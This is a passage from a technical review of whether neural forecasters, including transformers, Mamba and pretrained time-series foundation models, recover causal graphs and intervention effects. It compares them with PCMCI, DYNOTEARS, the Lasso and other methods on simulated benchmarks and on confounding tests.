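On the standard test system, which has ten series, the method always returns 30 arrows when k = 3. The true graphs had 27.3 arrows on average, so even a perfect ranking would include an average of 2.7 false ones, for a precision of 0.91, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.95. The transformer scored exactly this, so its ranking was as good as the test could measure. A perfect ranking would have an F1 of only 0.71 with k = 5, and at most 0.54 with k = 1. Users with real data rarely know the right k. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing it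 from domain knowledge. They also tried keeping every input with more than an equal share of the relevance, which worked about as well for short windows but produced more false arrows for long ones.

### Accuracy against causal discovery algorithms

The standard system is linear, with Gaussian noise and delays of up to five steps. Wang and colleagues changed one property at a time and simulated 50,000 to one million time steps, while most tests of smaller networks used 1,000 or fewer. Collecting 50,000 daily measurements would take 137 years. A random graph of the right density has an F1 of about 0.05 here, so high scores are much more informative than on Lorenz-96.

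The competitors included TCDF and three algorithms that are not typical forecasters. For each possible arrow, PCMCI tests whether the two variables remain dependent after accounting for selected other variables. DYNOTEARS fits a linear model with a penalty that favours few arrows, and VAR-LiNGAM fits a linear model designed for non-Gaussian noise. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Test system | Transformer | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM | TCDF |
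|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (linear, 10 series, 5 lags) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 100 series, linear | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 100 series, nonlinear | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 25 lags, linear | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 50 lags, linear | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Monotonic functions | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Piecewise linear and monotonic functions | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
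| Random MLPs, noise added | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Random MLPs, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 2 regimes, linear, 1 million steps | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 5 regimes, linear, 1 million steps | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 10 regimes, linear, 1 million steps | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The transformer does well in more settings than any competing method. On linear data, though, it does little or no better than DYNOTEARS, and VAR-LiNGAM matches or beats it except at long lags. VAR-LiNGAM scored 0.96 with 10 lags and exactly 0 with 25, which looks more like a numerical breakdown than a gradual loss of accuracy.

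PCMCI found every real arrow in all of these tests on linear data, so its low scores come entirely from false arrows. These always amounted to about 5% of the possible false arrows, with 25 out of roughly 470 in the standard system and 2,500 out of roughly 49,700 with 100 series. A significance test at the 5% level allows this many errors by design. The recall of 1.00 contradicts Wang and colleagues' explanation that PCMCI has weaker detection power in large systems. A stricter threshold, or the same limit of three arrows per series, would probably have removed most of the false arrows.

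The transformer's lead is more convincing on nonlinear data, though still uneven. Wang and colleagues ran PCMCI with partial correlation, a test designed for linear relationships, and it still scored close to the transformer on two of the nonlinear systems and slightly higher on another. With 100 nonlinear series, PCMCI found 80% of the real arrows and the transformer 60%, but PCMCI also reported about 2,500 false ones. The transformer kept an F1 of about 0.95 on nonlinear data with long lags. The published scores of PCMCI, DYNOTEARS and the Granger tests on these data are identical to their scores on the linear data, so they can't be used for comparison.

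In the tests with several regimes, the simulator divided the record into segments and drew a new random graph for each, which puts methods that look for one graph in the whole record at a disadvantage. With two linear regimes, the transformer's F1 rose from 0.62 with 50,000 steps of data to 0.79 with one million. With ten regimes, it rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, so even a million steps left most of the arrows wrong. The transformer needed much less data when each new regime changed only a small part of the previous graph, or when it received the current regime's number as an extra input. Wang and colleagues warn that a flexible network with too little data may rely on spurious correlations. They also observed that their networks tend to give recent inputs too much relevance, even when the real causes lie further back.

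Tests on CausalTime, a benchmark of realistic air-quality, traffic and medical data, confirm that recovering the causal graph does not require a transformer. For these smaller datasets, Wang and colleagues reduced the transformer to one layer with one attention head and added a penalty on its gradients, so it was no longer trained only to forecast. Its AUROC was 0.87 on air quality, 0.70 on traffic and 0.72 on the medical data. A two-layer MLP with a similar gradient readout scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87, the last being the best medical result of all 16 methods.

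Wang and colleagues also tested Chronos-2, a large forecasting model pretrained on many time series, on three linear systems. Without further training, it forecast well, but the causal graphs recovered from it were poor. Fine-tuning it on data from each system improved both the forecasts and the graphs, as did adding labels that helped it tell the series apart.

### Hidden variables and the proposed repair

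The transformer's accuracy fell as Wang and colleagues added hidden variables to the standard system:

| Hidden variables | False arrows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

They conclude that transformers are prone to learning spurious links when variables are hidden. The theorem gives good reason to expect this, but these scores are weak evidence for it. The numbers in every row are consistent with 30 reported arrows, three for each of the ten recorded series. With ten variables hidden, only about 13 real arrows remained between recorded series, so about 17 of the 30 had to be false whatever the network had learned. The limit of three arrows per series could also hide further false ones.

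PCMCI, which does not fix the number of arrows, provides better evidence. Its false arrows rose from 25 with no hidden variables to 53 with ten, and its 5% error rate accounts for only about 24 of the 53. The hidden variables must have created many false dependencies between the recorded series, and an accurate forecaster would use those dependencies. DYNOTEARS kept a precision of 1.00 and an F1 of at least 0.93 throughout. Wang and colleagues attribute such robustness to methods that favour sparse graphs.

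They propose to fix this by passing the transformer's graph to L-PCMCI, a version of PCMCI that allows for hidden common causes. On its own, L-PCMCI has to search a very large number of possible graphs. Restricting it to the arrows that the transformer found greatly reduces the computation, but it then cannot recover an arrow that the transformer missed. In their simulations, the combination was substantially more accurate than the transformer alone.

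An extension of the river example shows how independence tests can correct a forecaster's graph. Suppose that a dam releases a random amount of water W into the first river each day, so that

X(t) = Z(t−1) + W(t−1) + e(t)

and that the rain Z remains unrecorded. The best forecast of Y(t) is now 0.5 × X(t−1) − 0.5 × W(t−2), because subtracting the release leaves a cleaner measure of the rain. The forecaster's graph therefore has two false arrows into Y, one from the first river and one from the dam. But a test that leaves X out finds no relationship at all between W and Y, which removes the arrow from the dam. It also counts against the arrow from X, since the released water would otherwise have reached the second river too. The remaining dependence between X and Y must then come from a hidden common cause.

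This reasoning needs a series like W. The two river records alone also fit the rival system, so from them L-PCMCI can at best mark the arrow as undecided.

Wang and colleagues handle instantaneous effects similarly. They add every possible arrow within a time step to the transformer's graph, then use an algorithm that can test for such effects, such as PCMCI+, to remove the unsupported arrows.

### Attention compared with gradients

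Attention weights already resemble a graph, with a number for how much each item draws on every other. Wang and colleagues compared them with LRP in transformers with one and four layers. In the one-layer networks, graphs based on attention were fairly accurate and agreed well with LRP. In the four-layer networks, attention revealed little about the structure the network had learned, while LRP still recovered it.

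The difference arises because each layer mixes the items. By the second layer, the item for yesterday's flow in the first river also contains information about rainfall and earlier flows, so heavy attention to it may reflect the use of any of these. Other parts of the network can then strengthen or cancel what attention passes on. A gradient covers every step between input and prediction, while attention weights, like products of a network's weight matrices, cover only some of them.

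Wang and colleagues also changed each input by one standard deviation and found that the resulting changes in the forecasts correlated strongly with the relevance scores. This supports LRP as a description of the network, but, like clamping in smaller networks, the test does not independently check the system that produced the data.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues are more optimistic about attention in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*. They derive a causal interpretation of attention in GPT models, deep transformers trained to predict the next token of a sequence. They propose using this interpretation to find the causal structure behind individual sequences, with a confidence score. The four-layer results suggest that any such graph should be checked against gradients or changes to the input.

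### How training leads attention to the true graph

The theorem describes a network that already fits the data, but not how training produces one. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies the training process on a task simple enough for a proof.

Each example is a sequence of symbols. Most positions have one parent, an earlier position whose symbol affects theirs, and the rest have none. The parents are the same in all sequences, but each sequence has its own table π of transition probabilities, the chance of each symbol given the parent's symbol. The last symbol is random, and the network must predict the one that follows it according to π. To do this well, the network has to identify which position is the parent of which and estimate π from that sequence.

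A two-layer transformer can solve the task. In the first layer, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's symbol. In the second layer, the last position attends to every position whose parent has the same symbol as the last position, and averages the symbols at those positions. If the last symbol is A, the network predicts B with a probability equal to the fraction of earlier positions with parent A that contain B. When every parent is simply the preceding position, this mechanism is an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and predicts what came next.

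Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds this solution. At the start of training, each position attends equally to all earlier ones. They calculated how strongly the gradient pushes position i to attend to position j, and found that for the true parent this push is proportional to the chi-squared mutual information between the two symbols. For a given π, this is

I(A; B) = Σ P(a) P(b) [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) − 1 ]²

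where the sum runs over all pairs of symbols. It is zero if A and B are independent and grows with the dependence between them. For any other position j, the push is at most the average of two such quantities, the information that the parent carries about i and the information that j carries about i.

The data processing inequality implies that if j is related to i only through i's parent, j cannot carry more information about i than the parent does. Suppose there are two symbols and each position keeps its parent's symbol with probability 0.9. The parent's chi-squared information is 0.64, while that of a grandparent, or of a sibling with the same parent, is 0.41. Nichani and colleagues' formula then gives a push of 0.64 toward attending to the parent and 0.51 toward attending to either of the others. Attention to the parent grows fastest, and by the end of the first stage of training it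 takes up nearly all of the position's attention. The sibling gets almost none, even though it correlates with i, and it has no effect on i.

The trained network also predicts well for tables π unlike those in training, as long as no transition is too rare. It is therefore robust to one kind of distribution shift, where the strengths of the effects change but the graph stays the same.

The proof applies to a simplified model. Nichani and colleagues fixed most of its weights in a pattern they had observed in fully trained networks, trained the two attention layers one after the other, and assumed long sequences and unlimited data. Every parent also appears in the network's input. The same reasoning suggests that if one were hidden, attention would shift to the most informative substitute, such as a sibling.

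The argument requires each position to have at most one parent, so that the graph is a tree or a set of trees. Suppose C and an earlier position D both depend on A and B. D may then carry more information about C than either A or B does alone, so the position with the strongest statistical dependence may not be a cause of C. In experiments with two or three parents per position, Nichani and colleagues found that each attention head still learned to attend to a different parent under ordinary training, but they had no proof of this.

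### Extensions since 2025

*Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for nodes with several parents by changing what the network optimizes. Attention heads trained to maximize ordinary mutual information all settled on the same parent. The paper instead gives each head its own measure to maximize, based on how the outcome depends on one particular parent, and the heads then recover the whole graph. This is a method of causal discovery that uses attention weights, and it does not show that training on prediction alone would recover the graph.

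*How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept one parent per position but let the graph vary. The network is given several sequences that share an unknown graph and has to infer the parents from them, while the transition table stays fixed throughout training. The ideal solution computes the posterior probability of each possible parent for each position, based on how well that parent's symbols predict the position's symbols across the sequences. Wei and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer whose attention weights equal these probabilities, and found that trained networks come close to it. They also proved that, at the start of training, no other position receives a larger gradient than the true parent. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) had described a three-layer circuit for a related task, in which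 the network selects the right causal structure from the context.

Less varied training data can lead to a different solution. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer trained on sequences in which a trigger symbol appears twice. At the second trigger, the model must output the symbol that followed the first. If the distance between the two triggers varies enough in training, the model learns to find the earlier trigger. Otherwise it learns a shortcut based on position, which works on the training data but fails when the distances change.

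All these tasks use only earlier positions as inputs, so the inputs never include effects of the outcome being predicted. *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training* (Zhang, Zhang and Fang, 2026) studies a case where the inputs include both causes and effects. Effects usually contain extra information about the outcome, so the most accurate predictor would normally use them. The paper proves for a simplified transformer that if the causal inputs correlate strongly with one another, the weights for the causes grow quickly and crowd out the effects, so the network relies almost entirely on the causes. This result depends on that correlation and is a side effect of gradient descent, since the training objective does not reward ignoring the effects.

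Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a GPT-style transformer on text describing data from linear structural causal models. They report that the transformer could answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions, even for causal models for which it had seen only interventional data. They could also decode the causal model from the transformer's internal activations. But the training text included the results of interventions, which supply information that purely observational data lack.

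## A claimed causal readout that failed its controls

Researchers have to run a trained network on data to get a graph from gradients or clamping. Multiplying the network's weight matrices would be quicker. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) report in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure* that this seemed to work at first, but that the finding then failed five controls they ran.

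Their forecaster was Mamba, a recurrent design like the LSTM but with a different rule for updating its memory. They trained it only to predict the next values of K series. An input matrix W_in turns the current K values into d internal numbers, and an output matrix W_out turns d internal numbers into K forecasts. The readout is

S = |W_out W_in|

where the entry in row i and column j is the score for an arrow from series j to series i. In early experiments on simulated linear systems, S recovered the Granger graph very reliably. Adding data from interventions seemed to help the network more than it helped ordinary regression, with p < 10⁻⁵ in all 12 settings.

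### Simpler models in place of Mamba

The first control tests whether the result depends on Mamba at all. Lade and colleagues replaced it with a linear bottleneck, which forecasts the next values as W_out W_in x(t) with nothing in between. S then holds the absolute coefficients of a linear regression on the previous time step. They compared five designs of equal capacity on six simulated systems, with ten training runs each. The linear model matched or beat Mamba on all six, including these four:

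| System | Mamba, AUROC | Linear bottleneck, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear chain, 5 series | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random linear graph, 10 series | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Switching regimes, 3 series | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Lorenz, 3 series | 0.52 | 0.94 |

The Lorenz gap is large, but AUROC here depends entirely on where one false arrow ranks, because the other five possible arrows between different variables in the classic three-variable Lorenz system are real. Mamba's score also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Lade and colleagues conclude that Mamba was at best reproducing a simple regression while using more parameters.

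Next they compared the bottleneck with tuned regression methods, above all the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The bottleneck recovered the graph better than the best of these methods in 6 of 48 test settings and forecast better in none. On a separate set of simulated systems with 20 series, the Lasso reached an AUROC of 0.98 and the bottleneck 0.73.

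The 48 settings suit the Lasso well because each forecast has 160 candidate inputs (20 series at 8 lags) and the records were only 150 or 300 steps long. The control is also a poor test of the original hope that causal structure comes as a by-product of good forecasting, since the bottleneck model always forecast worse than the Lasso. The comparison does rule out the bottleneck as a useful method of causal discovery under these conditions.

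### Lorenz-96 and a climate graph with arrows true by definition

For the third control, Lade and colleagues compared the readout with established causal discovery methods on climate records, share prices and Lorenz-96. Only Lorenz-96 has an undisputed graph, because it is a simulation. The table shows AUROC for the six main methods. Ridge is a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients without setting them to zero. The lagged bottleneck is a variant that takes several past steps as separate inputs.

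| Method | Lorenz-96 | Climate, original graph | Climate, corrected graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCMCI | 0.986 | 0.771 | 0.704 |
| Pairwise Granger test | 0.979 | 0.819 | 0.605 |
| Lasso | 0.974 | 0.799 | 0.630 |
| Ridge | 0.974 | 0.729 | 0.617 |
| Lagged bottleneck | 0.916 | 0.813 | 0.617 |
| Mamba readout | 0.722 | 0.792 | 0.864 |

The differences among the top four methods on Lorenz-96 mean little because scores with ten variables are already near the maximum, which is why *Mask2Cause* (2026) uses 100 variables to study the effect of sample size. The Mamba readout, however, scored far below the maximum. Of three additional methods, only PCMCI+ scored lower than the readout, at 0.669.

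Linear methods can do well on this system even though its variables multiply one another. Under constant forcing, the variables have a positive average, so a higher xᵢ₊₁ raises xᵢ on average and a higher xᵢ₋₂ lowers it. The effect of xᵢ₋₁ averages to zero. A ranking that put the arrows from xᵢ₊₁ and xᵢ₋₂ first and placed those from xᵢ₋₁ at random among the rest would have an AUROC of 0.83, which is higher than the Mamba readout's.

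The climate data are six monthly indices from 1962 to 2024, and the true graph comes from the research literature. The graph originally included arrows in both directions between El Niño, measured by sea temperature in the tropical Pacific, and the Southern Oscillation Index, which is based on air pressure. Lade and colleagues later removed these arrows because the two indices record the same physical signal with opposite sign. Neither causes the other, but any method that responds to strong correlation will report a link. With the corrected graph, the Granger test fell from first to last of the six methods, and the Mamba readout rose from fourth to first.

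That first place is no evidence that the readout works. The corrected graph contains only three of the 30 possible arrows between the six series: from El Niño to a North American pressure pattern, from El Niño to a North Pacific temperature pattern, and from the North Atlantic Oscillation to Atlantic temperatures. AUROC compares each of these three arrows with each of the 27 absent ones, which gives only 81 comparisons, and random rankings would have a standard deviation of 0.18. The Granger test came last by one comparison, behind ridge and the lagged bottleneck. Over five training runs, the readout averaged 0.820 instead of 0.864, and VAR-LiNGAM, which was not in the original comparison, scored 0.901.

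The correction may also have removed more than the two definitional arrows. The original scores are all multiples of 1/144, which fits six real arrows (6 × 24 comparisons). The corrected scores are multiples of 1/81, which fits three (3 × 27), so three arrows must have been removed. The paper accounts for only two, and removing the third could explain part of the change in ranking.

Lade and colleagues treat the corrected ranking only as a sensitivity analysis. In their published benchmark, they label each arrow in such graphs as causal, definitional, proxy or soft (only loosely supported), and repeat the scoring with groups of arrows left out. This shows whether a method's lead depends on a few doubtful arrows.

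### More data or interventional data

The apparent benefit of interventions came from comparing networks trained on observational data with networks trained on the same data plus interventional data. This comparison changed the amount of data as well as the kind. If the observational record has T steps and each of the K series is intervened on for another T_int steps, the combined record has T + K × T_int steps.

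To separate the effect of interventional data from that of extra data, Lade and colleagues added a third group of networks, trained on purely observational records as long as the combined ones. They attribute roughly 60% of the headline advantage to the extra data. Against the size-matched group, interventional data improved the bottleneck's AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.05. The original experiment, with 5 training runs, and a repeat with 20 had both found the same strong effect. More runs made the estimate more precise, but they could not reveal that the original two groups had been trained on different amounts of data.

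With ten series, the bottleneck still led the Lasso by 0.21, but mainly because the Lasso's AUROC had fallen by 0.19. The "intervention" replaced one series with random numbers at every step, which the Lasso then had to predict from the other series. When Lade and colleagues instead held the series at a constant value, the bottleneck's average advantage shrank to 0.002 and was significant in 3 of the 12 settings. When they added noise to the series, the average advantage was 0.008 and was significant in 6 of the 12.

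They call the random replacement non-standard, but experimenters do the same thing in randomized trials, and it can reveal a lot about the effects of the replaced series. The problem arose because the analysis also treated that series as an outcome to predict. Leaving the affected time steps out of the series' own equation, while still using them to predict the other series, would avoid this. So the control refutes the claimed advantage of the bottleneck, but it doesn't measure how much a well-designed analysis could gain from interventions.

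The fifth control tests whether the remaining gain is specific to the learned network. Under the same size-matched protocol, the bottleneck gained 0.026 to 0.054, while the pairwise Granger test gained 0.040 with 20 series and 0.095 with 30. A method from 1969 therefore benefits at least as much in larger systems. Lade and colleagues argue that methods that combine information across variables tolerate the random values better than the Lasso, which fits each series separately. That explanation is doubtful for the Granger test, which uses only two series at a time. Setting a series at random removes its dependence on any common cause, so some of the test's gain may reflect genuine causal information. Either way, the gain is not evidence that the Mamba network had discovered causes.

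### How far the negative result reaches

All five controls test one readout, S. In a linear bottleneck, S is the absolute gradient of the forecast. In Mamba, S omits everything the network computes between the two matrices, including its memory, so S can be poor even when the network uses the right inputs. Lade and colleagues did not compare S with gradients or clamping on the same trained networks, which would have shown whether the readout failed or the network failed to learn. Their results therefore do not refute *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks*, which relies on forecast errors, or the findings of Wang and colleagues, who used gradients, and Redden and colleagues, who used clamping.

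The systems were also mostly small and close to linear, which favours linear regression. In one setting with 20 series, 300 time steps and mild nonlinearity, the bottleneck beat the best tuned baseline in 87% of comparisons, by an average of 0.121. With stronger nonlinearity both methods failed, and with no nonlinearity the Lasso was preferable. Lade and colleagues did not vary the number of series or time steps in this test, and they do not generalise from the result.

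Neural methods did better in *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison of 11 methods on linear systems and Lorenz-96 under eight complications, including hidden confounders, measurement error and missing data. No method was best everywhere, but in most scenarios the strongest overall were neural methods, including cMLP and cLSTM, that were designed for causal discovery and not only for forecasting.

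The same comparisons apply to other readouts. A forecaster claimed to have learned causal structure should be compared with both a linear model using the same readout and a tuned sparse regression, to show whether the network adds anything. If the claim involves interventions, every method should get the same amount of data, and at least one should be a classical causal method.

### Benchmarks that reward shortcuts

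Even a method that beats these baselines may score well because of a pattern the simulator produces. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) describes one such pattern in data without a time order. In typical simulations, each variable is the sum of its causes' effects and its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the causal order.

Suppose A is noise with variance 1, and B is A plus independent noise with variance 1, so B has variance 2. Several algorithms choose the graph with the smallest total squared error. For A → B, the total is the variance of A plus the variance of B that A leaves unexplained, or 1 + 1 = 2. For B → A, it is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the algorithm picks the right direction. But if someone records A in units ten times smaller, its variance becomes 100. The totals are then 101 for A → B and 52 for B → A, so the algorithm picks the wrong direction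 even though the causal relationship hasn't changed.

Reisach and colleagues call the agreement between the two orders varsortability. They measure it as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, so a value of 0.5 gives no information about causal order. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed common practice. A baseline that sorts variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms of the time. After the researchers rescaled every variable to variance 1, both algorithms failed to recover the true graph. Some clues to causal order remain after rescaling. In a simulated chain of causes, the correlation between neighbours tends to increase along the causal direction, which makes it possible to guess the order better than chance.

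Time series are less exposed to this problem, because time order already gives the direction of any effect that takes at least one step. Lohse and Wahl (2024), in *Sortability of Time Series Data*, measured a varsortability of about 0.7 for simulated effects within a time step and about 0.55 for delayed ones. Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, tested how much varsortability helps DYNOTEARS, the time-series version of NOTEARS. On raw data from linear systems, DYNOTEARS had an F1 of 0.99 and the sorting baseline had 0.93. After rescaling, they had 0.82 and 0.81, and the baseline's regression with a random order had 0.79. Most of the arrows in these graphs were delayed, so regression could find them without any ordering. Rescaling did not affect PCMCI, VAR-LiNGAM or the Granger test.

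The scale of the data can also help detect whether an arrow exists. Weichwald, Jakobsen and colleagues won a 2019 contest on climate-like data with linear regressions, scoring each arrow mainly by the size of its coefficient (*Causal structure learning from time series*, 2020). Their accuracy dropped considerably when they rescaled the series or used significance tests instead of coefficient sizes. Lohse and Wahl later found a varsortability of about 0.9 in the contest's simulated climate data. For a linear bottleneck, S is the same kind of score the winners used, and it also depends on the units of the series.

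*AutoCause* (2026) reports that plain lagged correlation performed only slightly worse than the best causal method in each of several families of test systems, with F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.93.

Real data with a known graph offer a partial check. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) contains five years of flow measurements from over 1,000 stations on German rivers. The arrows in its graph follow the water downstream, and weather acts as a hidden common cause. One baseline draws arrows from smaller to larger rivers, and another uses only the delay with the highest correlation. Such simple strategies were robust, while many causal discovery methods performed poorly.

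River size is evidence of which way water flows, and *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) suggests that researchers could likewise treat variance order as an explicit assumption instead of an artefact to remove. The assumption would need support in each application. Lohse and Wahl found a varsortability above 0.9 in most data from a laboratory device built for testing causal methods, but only 0.07 for extreme flows on the Danube, where variance falls downstream. Sorting the Danube stations by increasing variance would put about 93% of the connected pairs in the wrong order.

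## Large pretrained forecasters asked what an intervention would do

Most networks in the preceding sections learn a single system from that system's own records. A time-series foundation model is instead trained once on a very large collection of series, then forecasts a new series from its recent history, called the context, without changing its weights. Some of these models also accept covariates, which are additional series that may help predict the target. A user can enter different future values for a covariate, such as next month's prices, and compare the resulting forecasts. Several studies in 2026 tested whether the difference between two such forecasts is the effect of changing the covariate.

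### Why planners treat forecast differences as effects

The tests mainly concern four models. Chronos-2, a transformer from Amazon, alternates between attention along each series and attention across the target and its covariates (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026, *Chronos-2*). It accepts covariates with known future values, such as planned promotions, and those known only for the past. Its multivariate training data are synthetic series that the developers coupled at random, with and without delays. TiRex-2 is a recurrent network that accepts the same two kinds of covariate, and its paper lists "scheduled interventions" among the covariates with known future values (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026, *TiRex-2*).

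TabPFN-TS treats forecasting as filling in a table. Each time step is a row with calendar features and the covariates' values at that step, and a network pretrained on synthetic tables predicts the missing target values. It needs each covariate's future values. *From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) notes that the model uses no lagged features. TimesFM-2.5, from Google, forecasts one series at a time. An add-on called XReg fits a linear regression of the target on the covariates at the same time step, and TimesFM-2.5 forecasts what the regression leaves unexplained. Google Research's *TimesFM-3* describes a successor that handles covariates directly, but none of the studies below includes it.

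Developers encourage users to compare scenarios. Nixtla's *What-If Forecasting*, a tutorial for another commercial forecaster, shows retailers how to evaluate the effect of different prices on sales. Ansari and colleagues changed a shop's promotion schedule, and then its customer numbers, and Chronos-2's sales forecasts moved as expected. They conclude that it can serve as "a simulator for strategic planning". But a forecaster that had learned only correlations would also predict higher sales on days with more customers. A shop can't set its customer numbers directly, and the extra visitors an advertisement brings in may buy less than the usual ones.

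### The confounding gap

Bai tested all four models on simulated data with known effects. The simulator has three variables:

Z(t) = 0.6 Z(t−1) + noise

X(t) = 0.5 X(t−1) + α Z(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = 0.5 Y(t−1) + β X(t) + γ Z(t−1) + noise

X is the quantity the planner controls, Y is the outcome, and Z affects both. The immediate effect of X on Y is β, which is 1 in the main tests. The strength of the confounding depends on α and γ. Setting α to 0 removes Z's effect on X, as randomizing X would.

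Each model receives 512 steps of context and forecasts the next 64 twice, once with X raised by one standard deviation and once without. Its estimate of β is the difference between the two forecasts at the first step, divided by the increase in X. The confounding gap is the average estimate from confounded contexts minus the average from randomized ones. A model that identified the true effect would have a gap of zero, but so would a model that ignored X, so Bai also reports the estimate from randomized contexts.

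Bai's theorem guarantees that an optimal observational forecaster will avoid confounding only when it has and uses the right adjustment variables. Recording the confounder Z up to the present may not be enough, because forecasting Y several steps ahead also requires future values of Z, and future values of X are evidence about them. When Z drives X, a high X is evidence of a high Z, which would raise Y further. If the user raises X in the query, the forecaster therefore raises its estimate of Z too, although intervening on X would leave Z unchanged.

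Bai's reference is a least-squares forecaster that fills in Z in this way. Its estimate is β + γg, where

g = Cov(Z(t−1), X(t)) / Var(X(t))

With α = γ = 1, the covariance is 2.23 and the variance is 5.20, so g is 0.43 and the forecaster estimates an effect of 1.43 instead of 1. In randomized contexts g is 0, so the gap is 0.43. Bai calculated this gap for each combination of α and γ and plotted the models' measured gaps against it. A slope of 1 means a model is as confounded as least squares, and a slope of 0 means it is not confounded.

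This reference sets an easy standard for the models at the first forecast step, which is the one Bai scores. Y at that step depends on Z one step earlier, which is the last Z value in the context. A forecaster that used this value would predict the correct effect without having to guess anything.

### Answers more confounded than regression

Bai fixed the design and the classification rules before running any of the four models. The table shows the main results. TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 ran on a smaller set of simulations, and TabPFN-TS cannot use covariates whose future values are unknown.

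| Forecaster | Slope, Z hidden | Slope, past of Z supplied | Gap left when future of Z supplied | Estimate from randomized contexts, Z hidden (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% | 0.84 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% | 0.95 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | – | 89% | 0.88 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with XReg | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% | 1.32 |

No model has a slope below 1, and three of the four are more confounded than the regression. Bai attributes the excess to timing. Y keeps half of its value at each step, so a lasting increase in X takes several steps to reach its full effect. The least-squares forecaster takes the previous Y as an input, so it can separate the immediate effect from this build-up. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 forecasts instead include most of the long-run association from the first step. Compared with a regression that omits the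 previous Y, their slopes are between 0.94 and 1.17. XReg is such a regression, which also explains why TimesFM-2.5 overestimates the effect in randomized contexts.

Slopes above 1.4 fit none of the categories Bai had registered, so they are formally "unclassified", and the label for more-than-regression confounding is exploratory. A longer context did not solve the problem. When the past of Z was supplied and confounding was moderate to strong, Chronos-2's gap fell only from 0.98 at 512 steps to 0.85 at 2,048.

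The models also estimated effects that did not exist. When Bai set β to 0, so that X had no effect on Y, the estimates from confounded contexts were 0.47 for Chronos-2, 0.48 for TiRex-2 and 0.72 for TimesFM-2.5, while the regression reference gave 0.42. TabPFN-TS estimated 0.44 even when given the future values of Z. In randomized contexts, all four models' estimates were almost exactly zero.

### Missing information and unused information

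If Z is hidden, a wrong answer may be unavoidable, as it is for the two rivers when nobody has recorded the rain. To separate this case from a failure to use the available information, Bai built pairs of systems that produce the same distribution of X and Y but have different effects. In both systems of one such pair, X is Z plus noise of variance 1, and Z also has variance 1. The outcomes are

System A: Y = X + Z + noise with standard deviation 2.5

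System B: Y = 3Z + noise with standard deviation 1.5

In both systems, X has variance 2, Y has variance 11.25 and their covariance is 3. Records of X and Y alone are not enough to distinguish the systems, but raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit in A and has no effect on Y in B. Bai measured how much of this difference each forecaster's estimates recovered, averaged over three such pairs of systems.

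Without future values of Z, least squares recovered −1% of the difference, Chronos-2 2% to 17%, and TiRex-2 5% to 6%. In this case, it is correct to give nearly the same answer for both systems. When Z over the forecast period was also provided, regressing Y on both X and Z recovered 100% of the difference. Chronos-2 recovered 75% and TiRex-2 34%, so missing information doesn't explain their remaining error.

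Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 fail differently when given future values of Z. In the main simulations, these values reduce Chronos-2's gap by about two fifths, so it partly adjusts for the confounder. TiRex-2 instead responds less to X, the variable the planner wants to change, especially when Z predicts Y well. Even in randomized contexts, which have no confounding to correct, its estimate falls from 0.97 to 0.63, and to 0.09 when Z has its strongest effect on Y.

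Bai found the same combination of good forecasts and poor effect estimates on simulated data from *DoTime* (2026), an independent benchmark of interventions. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 predicted the level of the outcome better than every other method that lacked access to the true answer. But they got the direction of the effect right in 68% and 67% of cases, compared with 77% for a regression that did not adjust for confounders.

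### What probes find inside the models

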